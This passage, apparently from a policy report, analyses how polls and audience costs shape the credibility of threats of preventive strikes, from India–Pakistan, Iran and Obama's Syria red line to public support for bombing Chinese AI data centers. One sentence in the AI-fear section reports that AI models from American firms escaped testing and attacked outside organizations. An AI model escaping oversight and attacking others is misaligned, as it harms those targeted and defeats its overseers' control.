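In the scenario, India's prime minister had warned that a nuclear attack would bring nuclear retaliation. Pakistan then dropped four small nuclear bombs on the barracks of Indian forces in Kashmir, and India's government was weighing its response. Some participants read that 82 percent of Indians supported using nuclear weapons, and others that 82 percent opposed it. Participants thought nuclear retaliation was more likely when they read that the public supported it, by 21 points among American employees, 25 among British employees and 13 among members of parliament. All three differences were statistically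 significant.

Foreign officials treat a country's polls as evidence of what its leader will do. Polls showing that four in five Indians opposed nuclear use made the threat less credible, but about six in ten participants still expected the prime minister to prefer it. The attack and the public warning had already persuaded most participants.

Public support also differed by about 64 points between the two invented polls, a wider gap than real polls usually show. If the effect is proportional, a 10-point change in support would change the share of officials who expect a strike by only 2 to 4 points, so winning over a tenth of voters would do little to make a government's threats more believable.

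Smetana and colleagues think officials see foreign leaders as more easily swayed by public opinion than their own leader, but only some of the results fit that explanation. When government employees judged their own leader's response to a North Korean nuclear attack, a supportive poll added only 6 or 8 points, compared with 21 and 25 points when they judged the response of India's leader. On Iran, however, a poll raised expectations of their own leader by 19 and 22 points, about as much as for India's. Participants may have thought that any leader would feel bound to answer the North Korean attack, which killed more than 42,000 people, whatever the polls said.

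This scenario differs greatly from a threat to bomb an enrichment plant. The participants were observers at a safe distance, and a government that expects bombs to fall on its own territory may read the evidence differently. They were also judging how likely a leader was to retaliate against another nuclear power after an attack. A threat to bomb a weapons program is a threat to start a conflict, so the target has more reason to wonder whether voters will allow it. By that reasoning, polls should affect the credibility of preventive threats more than they affected India's, but no experiment described here measured this.

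The nationality of the observers matters too. American and British officials work in democracies and may assume that leaders elsewhere worry about voters as theirs do. The researchers warn that officials might give public opinion less weight when judging China, Russia or North Korea than when judging India, which holds elections. In this section's other cases, Iranian, North Korean or Chinese leaders judge threats from an American president. Officials in Tehran or Beijing might think he is bound by polls, or that he can ignore them as their own leaders often can.

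### What Iran could learn from two attacks

Trump's decisions are some evidence that officials do not always heed public opinion. Three days before the June 2025 raid, Middle East Eye's *Far more Americans oppose US strikes on Iran than support them* (2025) reported that finding from a *Washington Post* poll. He ordered the raid anyway, and in 2026 he attacked again without majority support. JNS's *A slight majority of Americans support strikes against Iran, poll says* (2025) reports that a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey found 58 percent approval for the 2025 raid, but the survey came three weeks after the raid and so could not have helped anyone predict it.

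A simple calculation shows how quickly such a record can make polls useless to an adversary. Suppose that in early June 2025 Iran's leaders thought there was a 70 percent chance that Trump heeded polls and a 30 percent chance that he ignored them. Suppose also that either kind of president has a 60 percent chance of ordering a strike that voters support. If voters oppose the strike, the chance falls to 10 percent for a president who heeds polls and stays at 60 percent for one who ignores them. Polls showing opposition would then lower Iran's estimate of the chance of a strike from 60 percent to 25 percent (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6).

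In an invented example, Iran's leaders start out thinking there is a 70 percent chance that Trump heeds polls, and they lower it to 28 percent after he orders one strike against public opposition. The drop is steep because, in the example, a president who heeds polls very rarely defies them. When polls show the same opposition to another strike, the leaders lower their estimate of its likelihood only to 46 percent. After a second strike against public opposition, they lower it only to 57 percent, almost the same as if voters were in favor. Iran's leaders might instead conclude that Trump cares about opinion but expects it to improve once he acts, as it did among Republicans in 2025.

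An adversary that draws a general lesson from these two attacks is also relying on a biased sample, because it sees the strikes that happened but not those a president dropped after reading the polls. Since at least 2007, Americans had preferred diplomacy to force against Iran whenever pollsters offered both, and for 18 years no president bombed its nuclear sites. Four presidents, including Trump in his first term, may have been heeding the public, but they also had other reasons to wait, such as the risk to American troops in the region and, for some of those years, a nuclear agreement.

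Two decisions by one president are better evidence about him than about American threats in general, and a successor who wants to be re-elected may be more careful. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so its case is weak evidence of what the same president would do about North Korea.

By the end of 2026 Iran's leaders could hardly doubt that Trump was willing to bomb them, whatever Americans told pollsters, but they still hadn't accepted his terms. A threat works only if the target expects to be spared once it gives in, and Iran's leaders may have doubted this because their negotiators had been in talks with Washington shortly before the 2026 bombing began.

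## Whether a leader pays at home for an empty threat

Iran's leaders had to judge whether an American president would strike when the polls were against it, and what would happen to him if he threatened to strike and then held back. If voters punish presidents who abandon their threats, a president who has publicly promised to bomb may find even an unpopular strike politically safer than doing nothing, which makes his threat more credible. Political scientists call this punishment "audience costs" and have argued for three decades about whether it works this way.

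### How a costly threat separates the serious from the bluffers

A president who would never bomb a plant can make the same threat as one who would, so the target learns nothing from the threat if bluffing carries no penalty. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, proposed that voters penalize leaders who back down. He modeled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The penalty for backing down, which he called an audience cost, rises as the public confrontation goes on.

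A simplified example with invented numbers shows why audience costs would help the target tell a real threat from a bluff. Suppose a president who makes a threat gains 10 if the target stops its program, and loses a if the target carries on and he backs down. If he has no intention of bombing and thinks the target will stop with probability r, his expected gain from bluffing is 10r − a(1 − r). Bluffing is worthwhile only when r is greater than a / (10 + a), which is one in six if a is 2 and three in four if a is 30. Higher audience costs therefore discourage bluffers, but not presidents who mean to strike, because they don't expect to back down.

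Suppose that half of all presidents would really bomb. If presidents lose nothing by bluffing, they all make the threat, and the target's estimate of the chance of a strike stays at 50 percent. If audience costs deter four out of five bluffers, 100 presidents make 50 genuine threats and 10 bluffs, and the estimate rises to 83 percent. A target that would stop its weapons program only if it thought a strike more likely than not now has a reason to stop.

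Audience costs can also change what a president does. A president who rates a strike as a loss of 5 would not order it unprompted, but would order it to avoid a loss of 30 from backing down. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear bargaining, compared committing oneself this way to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. The tactic works if the other side can still back down. If both governments commit themselves before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up in a war that neither thought the stakes justified. Fearon expected democracies to gain most from the tactic because their voters can remove a leader. He also thought they would be more likely to escalate when they faced authoritarian governments.

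### What Americans said about a president who backed down

Fearon assumed that voters would punish a leader for backing down. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that they would. Tomz had over a thousand American adults read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbor. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to push the invaders back, then sent no troops. The invader won in both versions, so only the president's words differed. Disapproval of the president was about 16 points higher after the empty threat. When asked why they disapproved, respondents tended to mention his inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence.

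In other versions, the president went further before backing down. The penalty grew with the level of escalation, but mainly after fighting had begun. Adding a show of force to a verbal threat made no detectable difference. This fits poorly with Fearon's model, in which leaders signal their determination by increasing the penalty for backing down step by step before any fighting starts.

In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) suspected that a president's choice of words could increase the approval he loses by backing down. In late 2006 they gave 10,400 Americans a scenario in which a foreign government massed troops on the border of a smaller country. In some versions the president said that the United States would not tolerate an invasion, and in others he said that its military would protect the smaller country. He did nothing when the invasion came. He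 lost more approval after the specific promise of protection than after the vaguer statement.

A second experiment in 2008 covered every way the crisis could end. The president might stay out, win a concession, back down, or fight a year-long war that killed more than 4,000 American troops and either succeeded or failed. Winning a concession brought him the highest approval. In some circumstances backing down lowered his approval more than fighting and losing did, so a president who cared only about approval would fight a war he expected to lose rather than back down.

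This result is the best reason to think that an unpopular threat can still be credible. Trager and Vavreck point out that we can't learn a president's incentives from a poll taken on the eve of war, because people who would prefer peace may still think less of a president who gets it by breaking his word. Most Americans opposed bombing Iran in June 2025, for example, but we can't infer from that how they would have judged Trump if he had promised to bomb and then hadn't.

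The president's party also affected the results. After a lost war, Democratic presidents had higher approval than Republican ones, and after a peaceful outcome Republicans did better, particularly among independents. Trager and Vavreck argue that voters trust a choice more when it goes against a party's reputation. If a supposed dove goes to war, voters infer that the war was probably necessary. By this reasoning, a Republican president who bombs a weapons plant will get less benefit of the doubt than a Democrat who does the same.

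Both sets of experiments describe a threat to defend a small country from invasion. When the president backs down, the invader overruns the country, and voters can see the result. If he backs down over an enrichment plant, the plant keeps running as before, so voters probably punish him less.

### Two costs in one number

The usual audience-cost experiment compares a president who stayed out of a conflict with one who made a threat and backed down. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argued that this comparison mixes two complaints, since some people dislike the broken promise while others dislike the threat itself and would have disliked it just as much if the president had carried it out.

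To separate the complaints, they also measured approval of a president who threatens force and uses it. Let S be approval for staying out, F approval for threatening and following through, and B approval for threatening and backing down. The total audience cost, S − B, is the sum of a *belligerence cost*, S − F, and an *inconsistency cost*, F − B.

The table gives two invented cases, one in which the public likes the use of force and one in which it doesn't.

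| | Popular force | Unpopular force |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for staying out (S) | 46 | 50 |
| Approval for following through (F) | 56 | 36 |
| Approval for backing down (B) | 38 | 42 |
| Total audience cost (S − B) | 8 | 8 |
| Belligerence cost (S − F) | −10 | 14 |
| Inconsistency cost (F − B) | 18 | −6 |

Once they have made their threats, the two presidents have opposite incentives, but an experiment that measured only S and B would show an audience cost of 8 points for both and make them look equally committed. The president in the popular case loses 18 points if he drops the threat instead of carrying it out. Compared with saying nothing, the president in the unpopular case loses 8 points if he drops the threat and 14 if he carries it out. He therefore does better to back down, and a target that knew these figures would ignore his threat.

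A threat's credibility depends on F − B, the leader's approval after following through minus approval after backing down, which most audience-cost experiments did not report. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the traditional design may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and found that this concern varies considerably with the leader's constituency. In later work they found that hawks worry about the damage inconsistency does to the country's reputation, while doves worry equally about the damage done by belligerence.

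A president who listens mainly to hawks may feel bound by a threat that most of the country wants him to drop. Most Republicans approved of the June 2025 raid on Iran after it happened, so if Trump cared mostly about their opinion, he may have had more to lose by holding back than national polls suggested.

The name "inconsistency cost" is a little misleading. F − B compares a president who fought with one who didn't, so it includes what people think of the fighting. The −6 in the unpopular case means that voters dislike the war more than the broken promise. To find out whether voters care about consistency for its own sake, other researchers adapted Tomz's experiment so that some respondents read about a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then sent troops. He also lost support, though less than one who threatened force and backed down. Voters seem to dislike both kinds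 of inconsistency, but their opinion of the policy can easily matter more.

### Threats that leave room to retreat

Presidents rarely name a date and a target when they threaten force. For decades the United States has declined to say whether it would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. In 1991 George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein only that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons. In 2000 the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that even vague nuclear threats create a "commitment trap". He thought that if the enemy attacked anyway, a president would feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect his reputation for keeping commitments.

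Researchers tested this claim on 1,001 American adults, using invented social media posts by a fictional President Smith. In the control version, Smith announced that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. In the ambiguous version, he added that the response would be devastating and that all military options were on the table. In the explicit version, he threatened to use the nuclear arsenal. In the scenario, North Korea then attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and Smith responded with either nuclear or conventional force.

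When Smith responded without nuclear weapons after an ambiguous threat, his approval was statistically indistinguishable from that of a president who had made no threat (p = 0.63). After an explicit threat, it was significantly lower. Respondents who read the ambiguous threat also disapproved more when he used nuclear weapons than when he didn't. This matches the unpopular case in the table, so the threat did not trap him into using them, at least with the public. Neither kind of threat made people more willing to use nuclear weapons.

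A follow-up with 151 people suggests that respondents understood the ambiguous threat but didn't think it committed Smith to using nuclear weapons. Those who read it thought nuclear use was almost as likely as did those who read the explicit threat, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest difference. The experiment also made Smith easier to excuse than a president who threatens to bomb a plant and then does nothing, because Smith always retaliated in some way.

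American presidents have also long said "all options are on the table" about Iran's nuclear program. If the Okinawa result carries over, a president can back down after saying this and lose little support at home, but for the same reason Iran can learn little from the phrase about what he will do.

### Excuses and substitutes

Leaders who drop an explicit threat can reduce the public's punishment by giving a reason. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz gave Americans scenarios in which a president backed down and said that new information had made force unwise. They published the study in 2012, and wrote in a 2009 version that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when the president can shape how the public sees the crisis in this way. Miles Evers, Aleksandr Fisher and Steven Schaaf found in 2019 that people across party lines punished Trump, Obama and an unnamed president for backing down,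 but less so when the president said that retreat served the national interest.

A leader can also take a milder action than the one he threatened. Erik Lin-Greenberg, who ran the earlier experiment on American officers, found in 2019 that presidents who threatened an invasion and then ordered airstrikes or sanctions faced a lower audience cost than those who made the same threat and did nothing. He called this "backing up" rather than backing down.

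A president can more easily avoid punishment at home for an empty threat when the threat concerns a weapons program. The case for a preventive strike rests on an intelligence estimate, which can change. The president can announce that the bomb is now three years away instead of one, or that inspectors are returning, and few voters can check. He can also replace the air raid with sanctions or a cyberattack. But these options also make the threat less credible from the start to a target government that foresees them.

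The excuses may work because voters are judging competence rather than consistency. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) reports research its author did with the political scientist Nicholas Sambanis, in which Americans cared more about whether a leader seemed competent than about whether he protected the nation's reputation. On this account, earlier experiments overestimated audience costs because their bare vignettes gave no good reason for backing down, which made the leader look incompetent. Carrying out a foolish threat would then be no safer than dropping it, since both look incompetent.

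### Looking for audience costs in real crises

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard of Columbia University examined international crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence that leaders suffer politically at home for making empty threats. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) gives four reasons for this.

Leaders usually avoid committing themselves. They prefer to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", which lets them learn how determined the other side is without having to go to war. If they retreat, they can claim that the opponent's act wasn't the kind they had warned about, or that a minor sanction fulfilled the threat. Voters care more about whether a policy is wise than whether it matches an earlier speech. They also care about national honor, but they punish a leader who ignores a humiliation whether or not he threatened anyone. Authoritarian governments often fail to see how a democratic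 leader's voters constrain him, so that constraint may not make his threat any more believable to them.

Snyder and Borghard looked for cases in which the public opposed military action before the threat and then punished the leader for not carrying it out, which would show that leaders were punished for the broken threat itself. They found no clear example. Where leaders did seem to be punished, the public had been hawkish all along. In the 1898 standoff between Britain and France at Fashoda, on the Nile, the British government appeared to commit itself by publishing its uncompromising letters to the French. But the British public was already furious, and cabinet hard-liners were pressing the prime minister to stand firm, so he would have had trouble backing down even if the letters had stayed secret.

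Critics also doubt that experiments reproduce real politics. The broken threat is hard to miss in a vignette of a few sentences, but in an actual crisis it is one news story among many.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen great-power crises. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged the statistical evidence for the theory the same year. Earlier studies had concluded that democracies make more effective threats, but most of the disputes in their databases contained no threat of the relevant kind. When Downes and Sechser compiled a dataset of actual military threats and their outcomes, democracies' threats were no more effective than those of other governments.

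Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs, which the political scientist Kenneth Schultz called "dark matter", would be hard to see even if they were powerful. A leader who expected severe punishment for backing down would either carry out the threat or never make it, so the leaders who do back down are the ones who expected little punishment. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco 2018) describes the conventional wisdom as holding that no rational leader would incur costs large enough to observe.

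This reply is correct as far as it goes, but it makes the theory very hard to refute. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that historians can then see what happened to those leaders. In the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France gave Egypt a clear ultimatum and then backed down, and their publics didn't punish them for it. The theory also needs leaders to run some risk of punishment, since the target learns nothing from a threat that carries no risk for the leader making it.

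Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to estimate these hidden costs indirectly, using a model in which governments face each other in repeated disputes. They calculated how large each country's audience costs would have to be to explain its behavior. In their results, a country with higher audience costs starts more disputes because it expects to stand firm and its opponent to give way, but higher costs still lead to more peace overall. If leaders don't anticipate voters' reactions in the way the model assumes, the estimates measure some other source of stubbornness.

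The experimental and historical findings conflict less than they appear to. In experiments, people rate a president lower for breaking an explicit promise when nothing else distracts them and he offers no excuse. Historical studies suggest that these conditions rarely hold. A president who wanted to make a threat credible by risking voters' disapproval would have to be unusually specific and choose a cause the public already favored. But that public support would already give the target reason to believe him.

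Foreign observers also may not see democracies as Fearon did. When Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo asked people to judge which of two countries would stand firm in a dispute, respondents rated democracies as less resolved than dictatorships.

### Obama's red line in Syria

Asked about Syria's chemical weapons in August 2012, President Obama said that moving or using a large quantity of them would cross a "red line" and "change my calculus". He did not say what he would do. On August 21, 2013, a sarin attack outside Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, according to the American government, which blamed the Syrian army. On August 31 Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress to approve.

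Pew found that 29 percent of Americans favored airstrikes on Syria and 48 percent opposed them, while Gallup found 36 percent in favor and 51 percent against. The measure to authorize the strikes was heading for defeat in Congress when Russia proposed on September 9, 2013, that Syria surrender its chemical weapons. Obama put off the strikes, Congress never held a final vote, and inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tons of declared chemicals over the following year.

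Obama seems to have lost little public support at home by holding back from striking Syria. His overall approval in Gallup's polls was in the mid-40s in both August and September. In mid-September Pew found that 67 percent approved of his decision to delay the strikes and pursue diplomacy. The public rated his handling of Syria in general poorly, but those ratings could reflect annoyance that he didn't carry out the threat, dislike of the threat itself or despair about the war.

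The episode fits the unpopular case in the table, but it doesn't prove that the unpopularity of force protected Obama. His original words were also vague, and he got a substitute for the strike that he could present as a success. Any of these would have reduced the political damage. The threat may not even have been empty, since Syria gave up most of its chemical arsenal while American warships waited offshore. Supporters of the agreement count it as a concession won by the threat of force, the outcome that voters in Trager and Vavreck's experiment liked best. Critics note that Syria used chemical weapons again.

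Nobody knows whether Americans would have judged Obama better or worse if he had gone ahead with a strike on Syria. In April 2017, after another chemical attack, President Trump fired missiles at a Syrian air base, and Gallup found that 50 percent approved, 14 points more than had favored a strike in 2013. The president was a Republican this time, and the strike was brief and already over when Gallup called, but the difference suggests that approval of a strike can turn out higher than earlier polls imply.

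Most Americans didn't mind when the president decided not to strike Syria, even though its chemical weapons had killed more than a thousand people in one morning. They would have even less reason to punish a president for not bombing a weapons plant that has hurt no one, unless he had convinced them that it soon would.

The audience in this theory is domestic. Many of Obama's critics worried instead that Iran and North Korea would stop believing American threats. None of the experiments described here measured that effect.

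### Threats from Beijing

Fearon thought that leaders who don't answer to voters would find it harder to commit themselves to carrying out a threat. China is a test of that claim, and under a scheme such as MAIM it would make threats as well as receive them.

Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies Chinese nationalism, has argued that Beijing can make it riskier for itself to back down in a dispute by permitting anti-foreign protests, because the crowds may turn on the government if it gives in. She has also argued that it stops such protests when it wants to keep its options open.

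In 2019 Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported two survey experiments on how Chinese citizens judge their government in territorial and maritime disputes. When the government explicitly threatened to use force and then did nothing, people approved of it less, much as Americans did in Tomz's study. But vague, tough talk without action raised approval, as did telling people that restraint now would bring success later.

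If these findings hold in a real crisis, foreign governments should give little weight to Beijing's threats of unspecified consequences, because making them raises its popularity and failing to act on them doesn't lower it. An explicit threat to strike is more informative, but it is still a weaker commitment than the same threat from a democratic leader whose opponents can quote it, because the Chinese government can censor reminders of what it said.

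## Whether publics would back force against data centers

No polling organization appears to have asked a representative sample of people in any country whether they would support bombing a foreign data center. An American president threatening such a strike, or a Chinese leader judging the threat, would have to guess at the public's view from two tiny pilot studies, polls about AI in general, and research on nuclear programs.

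Most voters have had little reason to form an opinion, because the idea of attacking data centers has stayed among specialists. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether the prospect of human-level AI could tempt governments to attack their rivals, but does not cover voters' opinions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposed MAIM, denies that it advocates attacks. In late August 2026, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, in which Stokes discussed bombing Chinese data centers, and Global Times complained that mainstream American media had "largely looked the other way".

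### Two small pilots

Both pilots tested whether thinking about an AI crisis makes people more supportive of cooperation between the United States and China. The question about a military strike was incidental to that purpose.

One pilot study recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel of LessWrong, an online forum where many members think that advanced AI could kill everyone. About half, chosen at random, read a scenario in which they are president of the United States. China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, and China plans to give it control of the country's systems, including the military, within days or weeks. China seems to be hiding what it is doing, and no further reliable intelligence will arrive in time. The president's advisers consider this a plausible existential threat and unanimously recommend an immediate strike "using all available capabilities".

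Of those who read the scenario, 38 percent (about 8 of 21) authorized the strike. The sample is so small that, even for members of that channel, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 21 to 59 percent.

The other pilot used a similar scenario with about 40 people in the United States. Ninety percent of conservatives authorized the strike, compared with 20 percent of liberals. If half of the participants read the scenario, split evenly by ideology, that is nine of ten conservatives and two of ten liberals. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide in fewer than one such study in a hundred, but with so few people the true gap could be anywhere from about 27 to 87 points.

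Several features of the scenario push people toward a strike. Its advisers are unanimous and its president cannot wait for more intelligence, whereas real advisers seldom all agree and a president can usually wait. In the earlier formula's terms, the scenario sets L, the loss from a disaster, at its maximum and gives participants little reason to think that q, the chance of the disaster, is small. Other features may reduce support. "All available capabilities" can include nuclear weapons, and participants were told nothing about the odds of success or how China would respond. The scenario also never mentions data centers. Participants were judging an all-out attack on China, and some who refused might have agreed to bomb a few buildings. The pilots therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on support for a strike on a data center.

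People can want cooperation and still order a strike. The American pilot and a companion study with the same questions asked 79 people to rate their agreement with statements about AI from 1 to 7. Agreement averaged above 6 for the view that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI, and between 5.6 and 6.1 for the view that a joint international project would be better than a race. In the pilot with the strike scenario, conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly on such questions, but they differed widely on the strike. Almost anyone would agree with those statements, so the ratings are weak evidence of what people would give up for a joint project. Still, strong support in a poll for cooperating with China is not evidence that the same people would oppose bombing it.

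### What Americans fear about AI

Fear of AI is widespread in the United States and differs little by party. In a September 2026 Politico survey of 2,064 adults, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). The 17 percent share was the same on the right and the left.

The survey followed a summer in which American firms' AI models escaped testing and attacked outside organizations, as TechRadar notes, and current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.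 That share had barely changed since March, before the attacks came to light, so opinion of AI in everyday life seems to have been negative already.

These numbers are weak evidence that a majority could support a strike on a data center, because the fear they measure isn't of a particular foreign program. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and the best-known of those companies are American. Someone who fears AI itself would gain little from the destruction of a Chinese data center while American firms kept training their own models. In the formula, this person's s, the chance that a strike would prevent the disaster, is low even if q is high. A strike makes more sense to someone who mainly fears what China would do with AI. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worry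 more about AI agents acting on their own, but it's unclear which people the first group had in mind.

Most of the remedies Americans support are rules for companies at home. In the Politico survey, 48 percent wanted a pause in AI development and 31 percent wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. A year earlier, a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two thirds favored an immediate pause until developers could prove their systems safe. Its respondents' most popular choices to decide how development should proceed included international scientific organizations.

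People can favor the worldwide halt to large AI training runs that Yudkowsky proposed without favoring the airstrikes he would use to enforce it. Similarly, about eight in ten Americans call stopping the spread of nuclear weapons very important, but far fewer approved of bombing Iran.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, and found that respondents who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military uses of it. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Perhaps people who worry about AI also worry that an enemy will have it first. The finding hints that fear of AI does not make people wary of military action in general, but it is a correlation, and it concerns using AI in war rather than bombing data centers.

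### Losing the race and stopping the other runner

More Americans think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 36 percent called China more advanced and 12 percent chose the United States, while 18 percent thought the two were about equal and 33 percent weren't sure. Americans didn't clearly see their own country as ahead in 2018 either. In a survey that year, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 10 percent thought American AI research was the best in the world and 36 percent thought it above average, compared with 7 and 45 percent for Chinese research.

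Most Americans do not seem alarmed about falling behind in AI. In the 2026 survey, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent said it mattered little or not at all. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes stronger feelings, though it notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in the Apple and Google stores soon after its release in January 2025. So many people would probably not have downloaded it if they had thought Chinese AI was a mortal danger.

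In April 2026, a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries such as China. Voters who would risk falling behind for the sake of safety presumably don't think it would lead to subjugation, so they would have little reason to support bombing the leading country.

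One weakness in that inference is that none of these questions described the scenario Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, in which a rival has sole control of an AI that could disarm everyone else. Voters who are unconcerned about a Chinese lead in chatbots might react very differently if a president told them China was months from such a system.

A Gallup poll suggests that a rival's weapons program can raise public support for developing the same weapons, even when the rival has hurt nobody. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons in 2025 and 39 percent supported it. Support rose to 53 percent when Gallup asked about a world in which other countries were developing such weapons.

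But Gallup asked about building the same thing, and deciding to build kills no one at the time. A country that can match a rival's program has less need to destroy it. If the same people answered both questions, as in the Tyson Group poll on Iran, the rise may also come partly from repeating the question with a new fact.

Voters split 51 to 49 in May 2026 on whether the United States should coordinate on AI with other countries or act independently, according to Fox News (2026). About 6 in 10 Democrats favored coordination, and 6 in 10 Republicans preferred independence. Party leaders have also begun to disagree on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning the development of superintelligence in September 2026, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted the United States to lead. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that the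 Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing. If this division extends to the use of force, a Republican president who proposed a strike on a Chinese data center would probably begin with little support outside his own party, much as Trump did over Iran.

Public opinion on the details is still unsettled enough for leaders to shape. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reports that only 8 percent of Americans had heard a lot about their military's use of AI in the Iran war, and four in ten had heard nothing. In a July 2026 YouGov poll for the advisory firm Bondi Partners, 26 percent of respondents favored building more AI data centers in allied countries such as Australia, 32 percent were opposed, and 42 percent took no position (Bondi Partners, 2026).

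### Why opposition to local data centers is no guide

Pollsters have studied what Americans think of data centers in their own country much more closely. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) alone draws on more than 7,300 responses since June. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones 2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, including 48 percent strongly opposed.

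Americans who oppose data centers mostly object to their local effects, so this opposition does not show that they want foreign data centers destroyed. Gallup linked the opposition to concerns about the environment and quality of life, and 70 percent of Americans worried a great deal or a fair amount about the environmental impact. Those concerns don't extend to a data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses no American water or electricity. Opposition to local nuclear power plants has also reached as high as 63 percent in Gallup polls since 2001, but nobody interpreted it as support for bombing foreign reactors.

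Opinions on local data centers and on AI can also change separately. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to new local data centers rose 12 points after February and March, to 61 percent, while Americans' wider views of AI stayed stable. This suggests that fear of what AI might do is not the main reason for the opposition.

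In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 57 percent of likely voters wanted to keep out a local data center that came without AI safety rules. Opposition fell to 38 percent when the data center came with such rules, according to *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). Some opponents therefore seem to care about the AI inside, though people may also be more willing to accept any project that comes with a concession. These questions were about accepting a data center with or without safety rules, not about using force against one.

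In a June 2026 poll described in The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 29 percent of voters saw new American data centers as important to national security and to the contest with China, while 54 percent thought they weren't worth the strain on electricity, water and infrastructure. Voters who don't see American data centers as vital to national security may not see Chinese ones as a grave threat. But respondents had to choose between the two considerations, so some of the 54 percent may accept the security argument and care more about their electricity bills.

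### The attacks in the Gulf

*The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes the Iranian attacks on Amazon's Gulf sites in March 2026 as the first deliberate physical attack on private companies' data centers in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then listed dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American firms as targets. TechRadar reports that the attacks knocked some American warfighting systems offline, but it says Iran used missiles, while Balents says it used drones.

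Because Iran was already at war, the attacks show little about how a public would judge a preventive strike. Ipsos, Pew and Gallup asked Americans about the war as a whole, so their polls can't separate out reactions to the damaged data centers. Disapproval of the war rose in the weeks after the attacks, but in the same weeks undecided people were adopting their party's position and fuel was becoming more expensive.

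The Gulf attacks would still come up in any debate over a strike on China. Opponents could say that the president was proposing to do what Iran had done to Amazon, while supporters could say that Iran had already broken the taboo on attacking data centers. The attacks would also give Americans a recent example of what retaliation in kind looks like, and the United States has many data centers that could be hit.

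### An enrichment plant and a data center compared

Most research on preventive strikes concerns nuclear programs, so how well it applies to data centers depends on how people see the differences between the two kinds of target. The table compares an enrichment plant in Iran with a large data center in China. The last column gives each difference's likely effect on American support for striking the data center, relative to striking the plant.

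| Feature | Enrichment plant in Iran | Data center in China | Likely effect on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized danger | A bomb, whose effects everyone knows | An AI whose abilities experts dispute | Lowers it |
| Civilian use | Fuel for power stations | Email, payments, business records | Lowers it, unless the site only trains AI |
| Ownership | The state | Often a private company | Probably lowers it |
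| Deaths from the strike | Plant workers, with some risk of a toxic leak | Few workers, plus harm from lost services | Raises it slightly |
| Retaliation | Missiles at bases, blocked shipping | Possibly nuclear | Lowers it |

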